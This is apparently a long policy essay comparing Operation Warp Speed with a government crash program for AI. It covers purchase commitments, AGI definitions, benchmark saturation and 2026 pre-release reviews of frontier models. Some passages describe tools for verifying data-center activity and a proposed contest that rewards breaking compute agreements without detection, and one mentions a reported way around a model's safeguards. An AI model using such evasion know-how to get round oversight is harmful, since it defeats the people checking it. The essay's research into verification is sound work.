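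In December 2026 the UK government awarded chip contracts worth £146.8 million to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). It had planned to award them that summer. The chips are for a new £750 million public supercomputer, and the first of them should go into service in early 2028, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026). A further £250 million will pay for more specialized chips.

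The government calls this an advance market commitment, which by its own definition should mean buying from anyone who meets the specification. But RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) found it unclear in June whether the money was reserved for British companies, and the final contracts went to three named suppliers for hardware that won't be running for a year or more. These contracts look more like the advance purchase agreements that OWS signed.

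An outsider could check these deliveries fairly easily. The Scaling Inference Lab, a public project to test new AI hardware, plans to compare whole systems with those already on the market, according to ARIA's *Scaling Compute*. (ARIA is Britain's agency for high-risk research.)

The contracts are worth about $198 million, and the four largest American data center builders spend that much in less than two and a half hours. The contracts could still matter to three young companies and steer some chip design towards lower power use. They will not noticeably speed up the training of the largest models, because the chips are for running models and the supercomputer is for researchers and public bodies.

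### Passing the test without solving the problem

A company that gets paid for passing a test will focus on passing it. Fist and colleagues give the example of tools that infer what a data center is doing from measurements such as its power use. Early evidence suggests this may be trivial when the operator isn't hiding anything, so a prize for accuracy alone would reward a tool that fails when an operator tries to hide its activity.

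Fist and colleagues propose a contest in which each team would get a small cluster of chips and make mock agreements with the others, for example to run models but not train them. The organizers would pay teams for breaking an agreement without getting caught and for proving that another team had broken one. Fist and colleagues admit that no contest would attack the tools as hard as a foreign intelligence service would, so a winning tool could still fail in use.

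A government could also let judges reject a product that meets the specification but does not serve the specification's purpose. This raises the price. In the verification example, if the company believes that judges will reject a working tool one time in five, the top-up has to rise from $750 million to $937.5 million for the company to break even. Spending a few million dollars on better tests would probably be cheaper.

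### Targets that go out of date

AI changes so quickly that a specification can be obsolete before anyone meets it. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, the $5 billion training run in the first example would need about $830 million of computing a year later. A government that had promised $2 billion for the capability would then pay more than twice the cost of producing it.

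The British chips have the same problem. They will go into service about 18 months after the government set the standard, and bigger manufacturers will probably have released better chips by then. A government can avoid this by requiring the chips to beat the best ones on sale at delivery. But then a small company has to guess how much Nvidia's chips will improve, and will want a higher price for taking that risk.

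The target of a purchase commitment lasts longer if it describes a need and leaves the method open. Works in Progress recommends this approach and cites the carbon-removal fund Frontier, which asks for permanent and potentially cheap removal by any method. In AI, the need to detect whether a data center is training models may last for years, although the detection tool would have to keep up with new training methods. A commitment can also expire on a fixed date, so that a government doesn't pay for something it no longer wants.

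### Paying the companies already ahead

Open competitions often reward companies that need little help. OLIX raised $312 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion in August 2026, according to UKTN's *UK chip firm OLIX valued at more than £2bn after major investment* (2026), four months before it won its contract. Fractile had raised £165 million in May. The average British contract is worth about £49 million, so these two companies probably would not have given up without one. They may benefit more from having a well-known customer than from the money.

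The British government had also invested in both companies through its Sovereign AI fund. A government that owns part of a supplier loses money if it rejects the supplier's chips, so it has a reason to be lenient about whether they meet the specification.

This objection is much weaker in a field where nobody is far ahead. When Frontier launched in 2022 with $925 million, the world had spent only about $30 million on carbon removal, according to Works in Progress. In a later survey of companies that Frontier had paid in advance, 71 percent of founders said its launch had influenced their decision to start a company. That figure is probably too high, since people are likely to speak well of a fund that has just paid them. Still, verification is about as small a field as carbon removal was, and a large purchase commitment could draw people into it.

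Equipment could still give established companies an advantage. Fist and colleagues estimate that a cluster for developing verification tools might cost tens of millions of dollars, so they want the consortium to provide shared hardware.

### Whether companies would believe the promise

A purchase promise works only if companies believe the government will pay years later, possibly under different leaders. In August 2025, HHS announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, less than five years after mRNA vaccines gave OWS its main success. Most of that money was for development, not finished doses, so HHS did not refuse to buy a vaccine that had met its specification. But a company would have good reason to consider this decision before relying on a long-term promise.

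Pull funding depends on trust more than push funding does. If a government cancels a research grant halfway through, the company has already received some of the money, but if it cancels a purchase commitment, the company may have spent everything and received nothing. In the verification example, a company that thought there was a 50% chance of cancellation would need a top-up of $1.5 billion, twice the original amount.

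Britain's record is a little more reassuring. The Starmer government, which published the hardware plan, left office in 2026, and its successor signed the contracts for nearly the full amount. This was a mild test, because Narayan was still the AI minister and the sum was small. The government still has to take delivery of the chips in 2028.

The simplest protection is to set the money aside at the start. The World Bank held the donors' money for the pneumococcal commitment in trust. The Center for Global Development proposes a permanent "AMC bank" that would hold funds, standardize contracts and arrange independent checks. It also wants philanthropists to make some of the promises, because their commitments can outlast annual budgets and elections. Fist and colleagues want philanthropists to fund the verification prizes.

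The multiyear authority that the Commission requested would also help, since agencies could sign contracts that outlast a single budget. A later administration could still end those contracts, as the terms of OWS's contracts allowed. A company would be safer if the government put $750 million in a trust and could not withdraw it until the purchase commitment expired.

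## Clear success criteria in crash programs and in frontier AI

A government can put the money for a purchase commitment in trust, but the trustee still has to know when to pay it out. For this reason, D'Souza and colleagues include a well-defined technological goal among their five conditions for a crash program. The vaccine program had such a goal, but frontier AI companies don't agree on what they are trying to build.

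### What made the vaccine goal clear

The target of 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, told companies how much capacity they needed and how soon.

Target product profiles specified in writing what a vaccine had to do to count as a success. Program officials worked them out with the FDA and the companies, using common endpoints. An endpoint is the event that a trial counts, which in the main vaccine trials was a case of COVID-19 with symptoms, confirmed by a laboratory test. Pfizer's trial counted 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, which was about the same size, so efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. Pfizer had fixed the endpoint in advance, and neither the volunteers nor the staff who diagnosed them knew who had received the vaccine. The FDA, which was not selling a vaccine, then judged the result against a threshold it had already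 published.

Other parts of the goal were looser. Azar, the former health secretary, described it to Statecraft as enough vaccine for all Americans and an authorized vaccine by the end of 2020, which leaves open when all the doses were due. The companies won authorization early but fell behind on doses, although shortages of materials and staff explain the delay better than the vague wording does.

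The endpoint was exact partly because it was narrow. The trials counted cases of illness, so they could not directly show whether vaccinated people could still pass on the virus.

### Why crash programs suit the middle of the readiness scale

Before the pandemic, mRNA vaccines stood at about 6 or 7 out of 9 on the technology readiness scale that NASA and the Department of Defense use. Around level 6, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. D’Souza and colleagues think crash programs work best in the middle of the scale.

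Near the bottom, nobody knows enough to write a target product profile. A government therefore can't use pull funding, because it has nothing to check a product against, and it can't easily tell whether the researchers it pays are making progress. Near the top, the inventing is mostly done and the remaining work is to build many copies. D'Souza and colleagues call a program to do this an infrastructure mission. Their examples include the interstate highways and the $183 billion effort, in 2023 dollars, to prepare computers for the year 2000.

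The rule has at least one awkward exception, since the Manhattan Project began less than four years after the discovery of nuclear fission.

### Programs that succeeded and programs that failed

The table compares six programs by how they defined success and how mature the science was.

| Program | Definition of success | Science at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime flu vaccine | A safe and effective vaccine | Years of groundwork | Licensed in under two years |
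| Wartime anthrax vaccine | A safe and effective vaccine | Poorly understood | Failed |
| Fifth Generation computers (Japan) | Computers that reason and converse, plus a speed target | Immature | Roughly met the speed target, but computers could not converse |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | Broad machine intelligence, shown in three military systems | Immature | Useful by-products |
| Cancer Moonshot (US) | Half the cancer death rate in 25 years | Mixed | No notable cure so far |
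| Operation Warp Speed | An authorized vaccine and 300 million doses | Nearly ready | Authorized in seven months, with doses late |

The two wartime vaccines are the most useful comparison, because their goals were equally easy to state. The flu commission could build on what scientists already knew about isolating, growing and purifying the virus. Scientists knew much less about anthrax, and a clear goal did not make up for that.

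When the Biden administration relaunched the Cancer Moonshot in 2022, it also set a measurable target and a deadline by aiming to cut the cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. Anyone can check the result in 2047, but the target doesn't specify what a company should make. D'Souza and colleagues don't count the Moonshot as a crash program because its budget was modest and its schedule long, so its lack of a cure is little evidence of what a crash program for cancer could do.

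Azar objects to a Warp Speed for Alzheimer's disease on similar grounds. Azar told Statecraft that the vaccine program "was about execution. It wasn't about discovery." Officials had more than a hundred candidates to choose from, and they knew a vaccine was possible because most infected people recovered by making their own antibodies. Alzheimer's researchers are still debating whether the disease is caused by clumps of a protein called amyloid, tangles of another called tau, or something else. Azar would support a crash program once researchers had settled the cause and how a drug would act on it.

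Yet the FDA already has a way to judge an Alzheimer's drug. Trials measure how fast patients decline on a standard scale, and lecanemab, which the agency approved in 2023, slowed the decline by about 27 percent over 18 months. A government could ask for a drug that slows decline by 60 percent and set a deadline, but it still wouldn't know which approach to pay for.

### Two computing programs with loose goals

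Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. It also set a precise target of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences (small steps of reasoning) per second. After ten years and about ¥54 billion, its machines had reached roughly the bottom of that range, but the project had not achieved its original purpose. By then ordinary computers had become much faster, and few customers wanted specialized ones.

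DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan, and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. It wanted a broad base of machine intelligence, which it planned to demonstrate in a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for aircraft carriers. The vehicle learned to follow roads at low speed. DARPA gradually moved the money towards general improvements in computer speed. The goal was so broad that it could do this without admitting failure.

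DARPA later tried driverless vehicles again, this time with an exact goal. In 2004 it offered a prize for crossing a desert course, and the best vehicle covered about seven miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Sensors and software had improved a great deal since the 1980s, so the prize does not explain all of the progress.

Vague goals probably didn't cause most of these failures. The anthrax effort failed despite a clear goal, and a clearer goal would not have enabled 1980s computers to converse. The science was immature in both cases, and immature science also makes goals vague, because people can't specify a product they don't yet know how to make. Vagueness did some harm of its own by letting programs drift and making it hard to decide when to stop. Six programs are too few to separate the two effects, especially since writers usually pick such examples after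 learning how they turned out.

A government that wants to copy Operation Warp Speed should treat a vague goal as a warning about the science. When officials can't write a specification, it is usually because researchers don't know enough yet. AI might be different, because its products are already in wide use.

### Rival definitions of general AI

The most common name for the goal of frontier AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but researchers measure it in different ways:

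- **Economic value.** OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."
- **A human test profile.** *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at a well-educated adult and adapts human psychological tests to ten areas of thinking. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.
- **Comparison with a population.** Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose ranking a system against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, on ten mental abilities such as memory and attention.
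- **Learning.** François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills.
- **Speed of research.** Some analysts ask how much a system speeds up AI research itself, as AIR-10 does.

These definitions can give opposite answers about the same system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on learning or on a full human test profile did not, and the economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another researcher might sort them differently.

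Stronger models have not settled what counts as AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" with the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, dates AGI to the first large language models. Joscha Bach, one of the first researchers to work under the AGI name, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power than today's models.

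A government could write one of these definitions into law, but it would then need someone to judge whether an AI system met it. Burnell and colleagues want private test questions and an independent auditor, much as the FDA wanted controlled trials. They also admit that good tests don't yet exist for several of the ten abilities they list, including attention, learning and social cognition.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

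One contract did make large sums of money depend on AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the contract through its revisions. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to sell its technology, but those rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't specify which work counts or who decides.

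A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly replaced the earlier definition of AGI with a financial one. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test was more precise, but it measured profit instead of general capability. A narrow product with enough customers could qualify as AGI, while a general system that OpenAI gave away might not. The test also depended on a forecast of the systems' earnings, which the two companies could dispute.

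In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, although the research rights would expire after 2030 in any case. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it, so neither could be trusted to decide alone.

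Six months later the companies stopped tying their agreement to AGI. Under the amended agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026), and Microsoft keeps a license through 2032. Microsoft therefore no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI (Quartz, 2026).

The difficulty of defining AGI may not have been the main reason for the change, because the companies were also negotiating other terms, including a cap on the payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights. But two companies with expert lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried using a phrase, a profit figure and a panel to determine when AGI had been reached, and then chose calendar dates instead. A government that promised to pay for AGI would face the same problem with less technical knowledge than either company.

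### AIR-10 as a finish line

Laye wants the government to avoid that problem by setting definitions, benchmarks and tests for AIR-10, the system that compresses ten years of AI progress into one. The name comes from Anderson-Samways and Delaney's forecasting workshop report, *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), which Laye cites. They rejected other definitions of advanced AI as too vague, too narrow or too easy to meet without having a transformative effect.

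AIR-10 is defined as a system that makes research by leading teams on algorithms and new model designs progress ten times as fast. The definition excludes work on hardware and the engineering of large training runs. In the proposed test, an organizer would randomly assign research teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 or for one week with the candidate system. Judges who did not know which teams had used the system would rate the results, and the system would pass if the two groups did equally well.

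This is the closest thing in AI to a vaccine trial, with a control group, blinded judges and a threshold, but it would be much harder to run. If it needed 20 teams of ten people in each group, the control group alone would take 2,000 weeks of work, or about 40 years for one researcher, from some of the most sought-after people in the industry. Few of them still work without modern AI, so the control group might be unusually slow and make the system look better than it is.

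The definition also leaves out computing power. If both groups use the same number of chips at a time, the teams with the AI get a tenth of the chip-hours, and a system that thinks ten times as fast could fail because its experiments haven't finished. If both groups get the same total chip-hours, the teams with the AI need ten times as many chips at a time, which a company couldn't afford for all its researchers at once. A contract would have to specify which rule applies, and that could decide the result.

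Passing the test would not quite give Laye the ten years in one, either. If better algorithms account for two-thirds of the growth in effective computing power and more chips for the rest, as the estimates of sixfold and 2.5-fold annual gains imply, speeding up only the algorithms gives:

(10 × 2/3) + (1 × 1/3) = 7

A year would then bring about seven years' progress at the old rate.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney think nobody may ever run the trial. In that case, a panel of experts would decide, using any available data on the pace of research before and after the system arrived. Such data are hard to interpret, as METR found when it assessed Anthropic.

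AIR-10 does have one advantage over the broader definitions, because it describes something governments care about. Participants in a discussion reported by FAS (2026) thought benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk and preferred to ask whether a system could, for example, automate much of research and development.

### How fast AI tests expire

A benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score, is much easier to run than a trial of research teams. But AI companies now reach near-perfect scores on new benchmarks within months. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. If a government had promised in 2025 to pay for a score of 90 percent within two years, it would have owed the money after 14 months for something companies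 achieved without the promise.

ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules, lasted about half as long. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in results published by ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test.

That score came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information the model retains. On the standard harness, the same model scored 70.3 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for an earlier version, which scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. The standard harness retains only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one also preserves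 its reasoning between requests.

Either setup could be the fair one. The Decoder reported that, in a dispute over an earlier model, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always tests the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup makes comparisons fair. A government that had promised to pay for a score of 85 percent on ARC-AGI-3 would have owed the money under one setup and nothing under the other, so its contract would have had to specify the software as well as the score.

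ARC Prize's contest required teams to submit programs that run offline on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Scores of 85 percent counted towards the grand prize. The best entry scored 24 percent in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in 2026. The fixed threshold, private questions and controlled software gave the contest a clear success criterion, much like that of a vaccine trial.

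A test that companies pass quickly can still be a good one. Companies also met the vaccine goal, and by then they had a vaccine that people could use. A benchmark is a worse goal because a company's model can pass it without having the ability it was meant to indicate. ARC Prize itself cautions that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees and expects many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

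A single score can hide how reliable a model is. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could work alone for 12 hours on tasks that it completed half the time, but for only 70 minutes on tasks that it completed 80 percent of the time. A contract that specified the task length but not the success rate would let the seller choose the easier standard.

### Whether AI needs a finish line

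Defenders of an AI program can reply that some AI goals are exact. A mathematical problem doesn't change, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when AGI Society reported on it that month, but no panel had to decide what would count as success.

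Exact goals tend to need the least help, though. Companies can more easily train a model on a task when a computer can mark the answers, and Marcus expects current models to do best where results can be verified. OpenAI produced its proof without a government order. Goals that customers and researchers struggle to check, such as good judgment over a long project, are harder to reach and to put in a contract.

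A government could also pay for improvements as they come, without defining an end point. Unlike a half-finished vaccine, which protects nobody, a somewhat better AI system is somewhat more useful. Suppose the government paid for each doubling of the time a system can work alone at 80 percent reliability. Going from 70 minutes to a 40-hour week would take about five doublings, and so about five payments, without anyone having to agree on a definition of AGI.

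This would work as a contract if an independent tester kept writing new tasks. But the payments would mostly reward progress that companies are already making for their customers. The arrangement also has no natural end, which makes it closer to ordinary purchasing than to a crash program.

The strongest objection to a crash program is that private labs have advanced very quickly without an agreed finish line. They don't need one, because customers try the models and pay for the ones they find useful. A government buying for the public can't rely on that signal, especially if it wants something that few people will pay for, so the vagueness of AGI is an obstacle to ordering it.

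### Which AI goals would pass

A goal suits a crash program if outsiders can check whether it has been met, the technology is in the middle of the readiness scale, and passing the test would meet the need that motivated the goal. AGI doesn't qualify because its advocates can't agree on a test for it. It is also hard to place on the readiness scale, because today's models are already in everyday use but nobody can say how far they are from a standard that keeps changing.

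Secure software with computer-checked proofs passes most easily. Engineers have already built small systems this way, and the remaining work is mainly to do it faster and for larger programs. A proof checker can verify the result. More efficient chips also pass if the required efficiency rises as competing chips improve.

Tools for verifying what a data center is doing have clear success criteria, but they are probably still too immature for any support beyond prizes and shared test equipment. Fist and colleagues also want a government-industry consortium to coordinate building a fully verifiable data center. That would be a good target for a crash program once a few of the tools had withstood determined attempts to fool them.

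Supplying more power to data centers is an equally clear goal, because anyone can count the gigawatts connected by a given date. The technology is mature, so this would be an infrastructure mission, more like building the interstate highways than developing a vaccine.

AIR-10 falls in between. It doesn't yet work as a success criterion because nobody has agreed to run the trial or decided how much computing power each team would get. A government could fix that before promising any money by recruiting the teams, setting their chip allotments and appointing the judges. The FDA had similar rules in place four weeks before the first large vaccine trials began.

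## Regulation and company control in an AI version of the program

Operation Warp Speed (OWS) could save time at the FDA because no company can sell a vaccine in the United States without the agency's permission. American AI developers long needed no such permission for their products. President Biden's 2023 order on AI put some requirements on them, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land.

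Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given federal testers early access to new models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. A program modeled on OWS would have saved AI developers almost no time on regulation if it had begun in 2025, because regulation was barely delaying them. In 2026 the government began to create delays that such a program could remove.

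### How review before release began

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. On 2 June Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to design a voluntary review framework. Officials would measure models' hacking skills with secret benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which systems were "covered frontier models." Developers could then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release.

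The 30 days end when the company plans to give the model to other "trusted partners," whom the government helps choose. Ordinary customers might have to wait longer. Under the order, the framework also can't be used as authority for any mandatory license or permit.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter it received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

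The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The department lifted the limits on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

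OpenAI had meanwhile been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model to only about 20 government-approved companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials and said the company had made many changes during the talks (Fortune, 2026).

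### Whether this is a licensing system

Adam Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. He makes the argument at more length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, where he writes that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In his view, these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does.

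A White House official disputed reports that OpenAI had received a green light, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

The official has a fair point about the law in OpenAI's case, since OpenAI agreed to a request. The Anthropic letter is harder to reconcile with a voluntary system, because Anthropic had to obey it. A normal licensing system has published criteria and a procedure for appeals, and in June the government had neither. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after release.

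The administration said it had finished the framework by 1 August but didn't publish it. It later refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, or whether a company that joins may still share models with foreign governments.

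### How much time a faster review could save

Suppose a company's final safety tests take 21 days and the government's review takes 30. Done one after the other, they take 51 days. If both start on the same day, they take 30, so the review adds only 9 days to the company's own testing time. Vaccine makers saved time in the same way by overlapping their trials.

AI companies already do some of this. Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with American and British officials in the weeks before launch. The testing didn't prevent the June letter, so an early review saves time only if officials treat its result as settled.

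Review delays also don't necessarily add up, because a company can train its next model while officials test the last one. If every release waits 30 days, each model reaches customers 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. With six releases a year, the delay would grow by close to 180 days a year only if work on each model had to stop until the previous one was out. Revenue and customer feedback from one model do help with the next, so the actual delay would be more than 30 days, but probably not much more.

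Abolishing the review would therefore save AI developers perhaps a month, which the government itself added in 2026. That saving is about the low end of what OWS saved on vaccines.

A delay in release also harms research less than it harms sales, because the company's own staff can keep using the model. The June letter was more serious for research, because a lasting ban on foreign employees would have taken Anthropic's best tools away from part of its research staff.

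Unclear rules may delay releases more than the reviews themselves. The FDA published its 50 percent threshold before the large vaccine trials began, while the AI benchmarks are classified. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger its release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that developers consider building the 30-day period into their schedules. Many developers will probably plan for all 30 days even if officials need only ten.

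The FDA has 30 days to object to a vaccine trial, after which the company can go ahead. This deadline might be the most useful part of vaccine regulation to borrow. The June order limits how long the government gets access, but it doesn't specify what happens if officials find a problem on day 29. A rule letting the company proceed unless officials object in time would cost nothing and would limit the delay.

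Even a quick review burdens some developers more than others. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download and run. The leading Chinese models are open. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned in June that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. An open-ended delay could shift the race, though a wait of two or three weeks can't shift it much.

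### One government with several roles

In 2020 the government and the vaccine companies both wanted an authorized vaccine in large quantities as soon as possible. They argued about price, patents and delivery dates, but nobody in the government wanted to keep a working vaccine off the market. With AI, the government may want to get a model sooner for its own use but delay or prevent its release to everyone else.

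| Role of the government | In Operation Warp Speed | With AI companies, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | First orders worth $8.75 billion | Defense contracts worth up to $200 million for each of four developers |
| Regulator | A published standard, under existing law | An unpublished framework, officially voluntary |
| Security guard | No ban on sales abroad | A ban on foreign users of two models |
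| Military user | Ran contracts and logistics for a civilian product | Wants AI models on classified systems |
| Shareholder | Bought no shares | Took a stake in a major chipmaker |

The defense contracts are too small to give the government much leverage as a buyer, but the Department of Defense used a stronger form of pressure in February 2026. When Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for AI on classified systems, the department moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk," a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work, and the two sides went to court. Conner writes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic. Pfizer could refuse terms in 2020 because the government badly wanted its doses, but an AI company has less room to refuse if a rival is ready to sell a similar model.

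The government has far more power over a lab in its security role than as a buyer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $185 million a day. If a 19-day withdrawal cost it a tenth of its sales, the loss would be about $350 million, more than the most the defense contract could pay. The real loss is unknown, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Sebastien Laye's plan for an AI Warp Speed calls for the government to protect the labs from spies. The June letter came from a similar worry about foreigners, but it restricted the lab's customers and staff.

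Shareholding has so far mattered more for AI's suppliers. In August 2025 the federal government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, using money it had already awarded the company as grants. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the shares gave it little direct control. The more worrying part for anyone designing a Warp Speed for AI is that Intel had accepted push funding and a later administration turned it into ownership. A start-up that takes federal money to build chips or test equipment might now wonder whether the same could happen to it. The government affected Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases in June without owning shares in either company.

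### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

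The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, agreed on some deadlines with the companies in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

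The accord's duties are light. The auditors have no binding deadline, the board meeting is only an aim, and each company chooses its own auditor. The accord probably won't slow any of the six companies noticeably. It does show that a general promise can become a schedule in about nine weeks, and it put an intelligence chief in charge of following up.

### The argument that acceleration drifts into control

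Critics of government involvement in AI worry that a program of this kind would not stay within its original limits, even if officials meant it to. The argument has five premises:

1. A program that speeds up AI brings powerful models sooner, including ones that can help with hacking.
2. The more a model matters for security, the more officials want a say in who uses it and when it comes out.
3. Officials already have powers, such as export controls, that let them act without buying shares or asking Congress.
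4. Companies that have seen those powers in use give way to requests, and each concession becomes the starting point for the next request.
5. The pressure has no natural end, because the next model is usually stronger than the last.

Conclusion: the companies would keep their shares but gradually lose control over important decisions.

The second and third premises are well supported by events in June 2026, when officials went from a voluntary framework to a binding letter in ten days. The fifth is a real difference from Operation Warp Speed, whose exceptions gradually ended as the emergency eased.

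The fourth is less certain. Conner reads OpenAI's limited release as a response to what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). Both may be true, since a company can cooperate early and still concede more after seeing a rival punished. The James Madison Institute predicts that a later administration will use any regulatory choke point as a tool of political power. Adam Thierer thought that had already happened, and said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). Conner concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos in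 the same way.

The first premise is the weakest. All of the 2026 measures came without an acceleration program, so the drift, if there is one, can start without one. A program could still add to the drift by making companies dependent on federal support. Moderna needed federal money, so it accepted terms that Pfizer refused. An AI company that relied on priority ratings or government computing time would likewise have more to lose in a dispute.

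### Why the government's leverage has limits

Defenders of the program can answer that officials have gained much less control than the June headlines suggested. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. Anthropic kept its models, prices and staff, and it criticized the government publicly on the day the letter arrived. It also fought the Pentagon in court, which a company under real state control could hardly do.

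Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system unless it rested on a statute. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate models that developers publish for download. Developers could also decline to join the review framework, at least on paper.

The legal reply is strong against a general licensing system but weaker against a letter like the one Anthropic received. Export controls rest on existing law, and Anthropic obeyed within hours. Its customers might have moved to a competitor before a court ruled. The restrictions ended quickly because officials were satisfied, which shows that the officials were reasonable but also that they controlled the decision.

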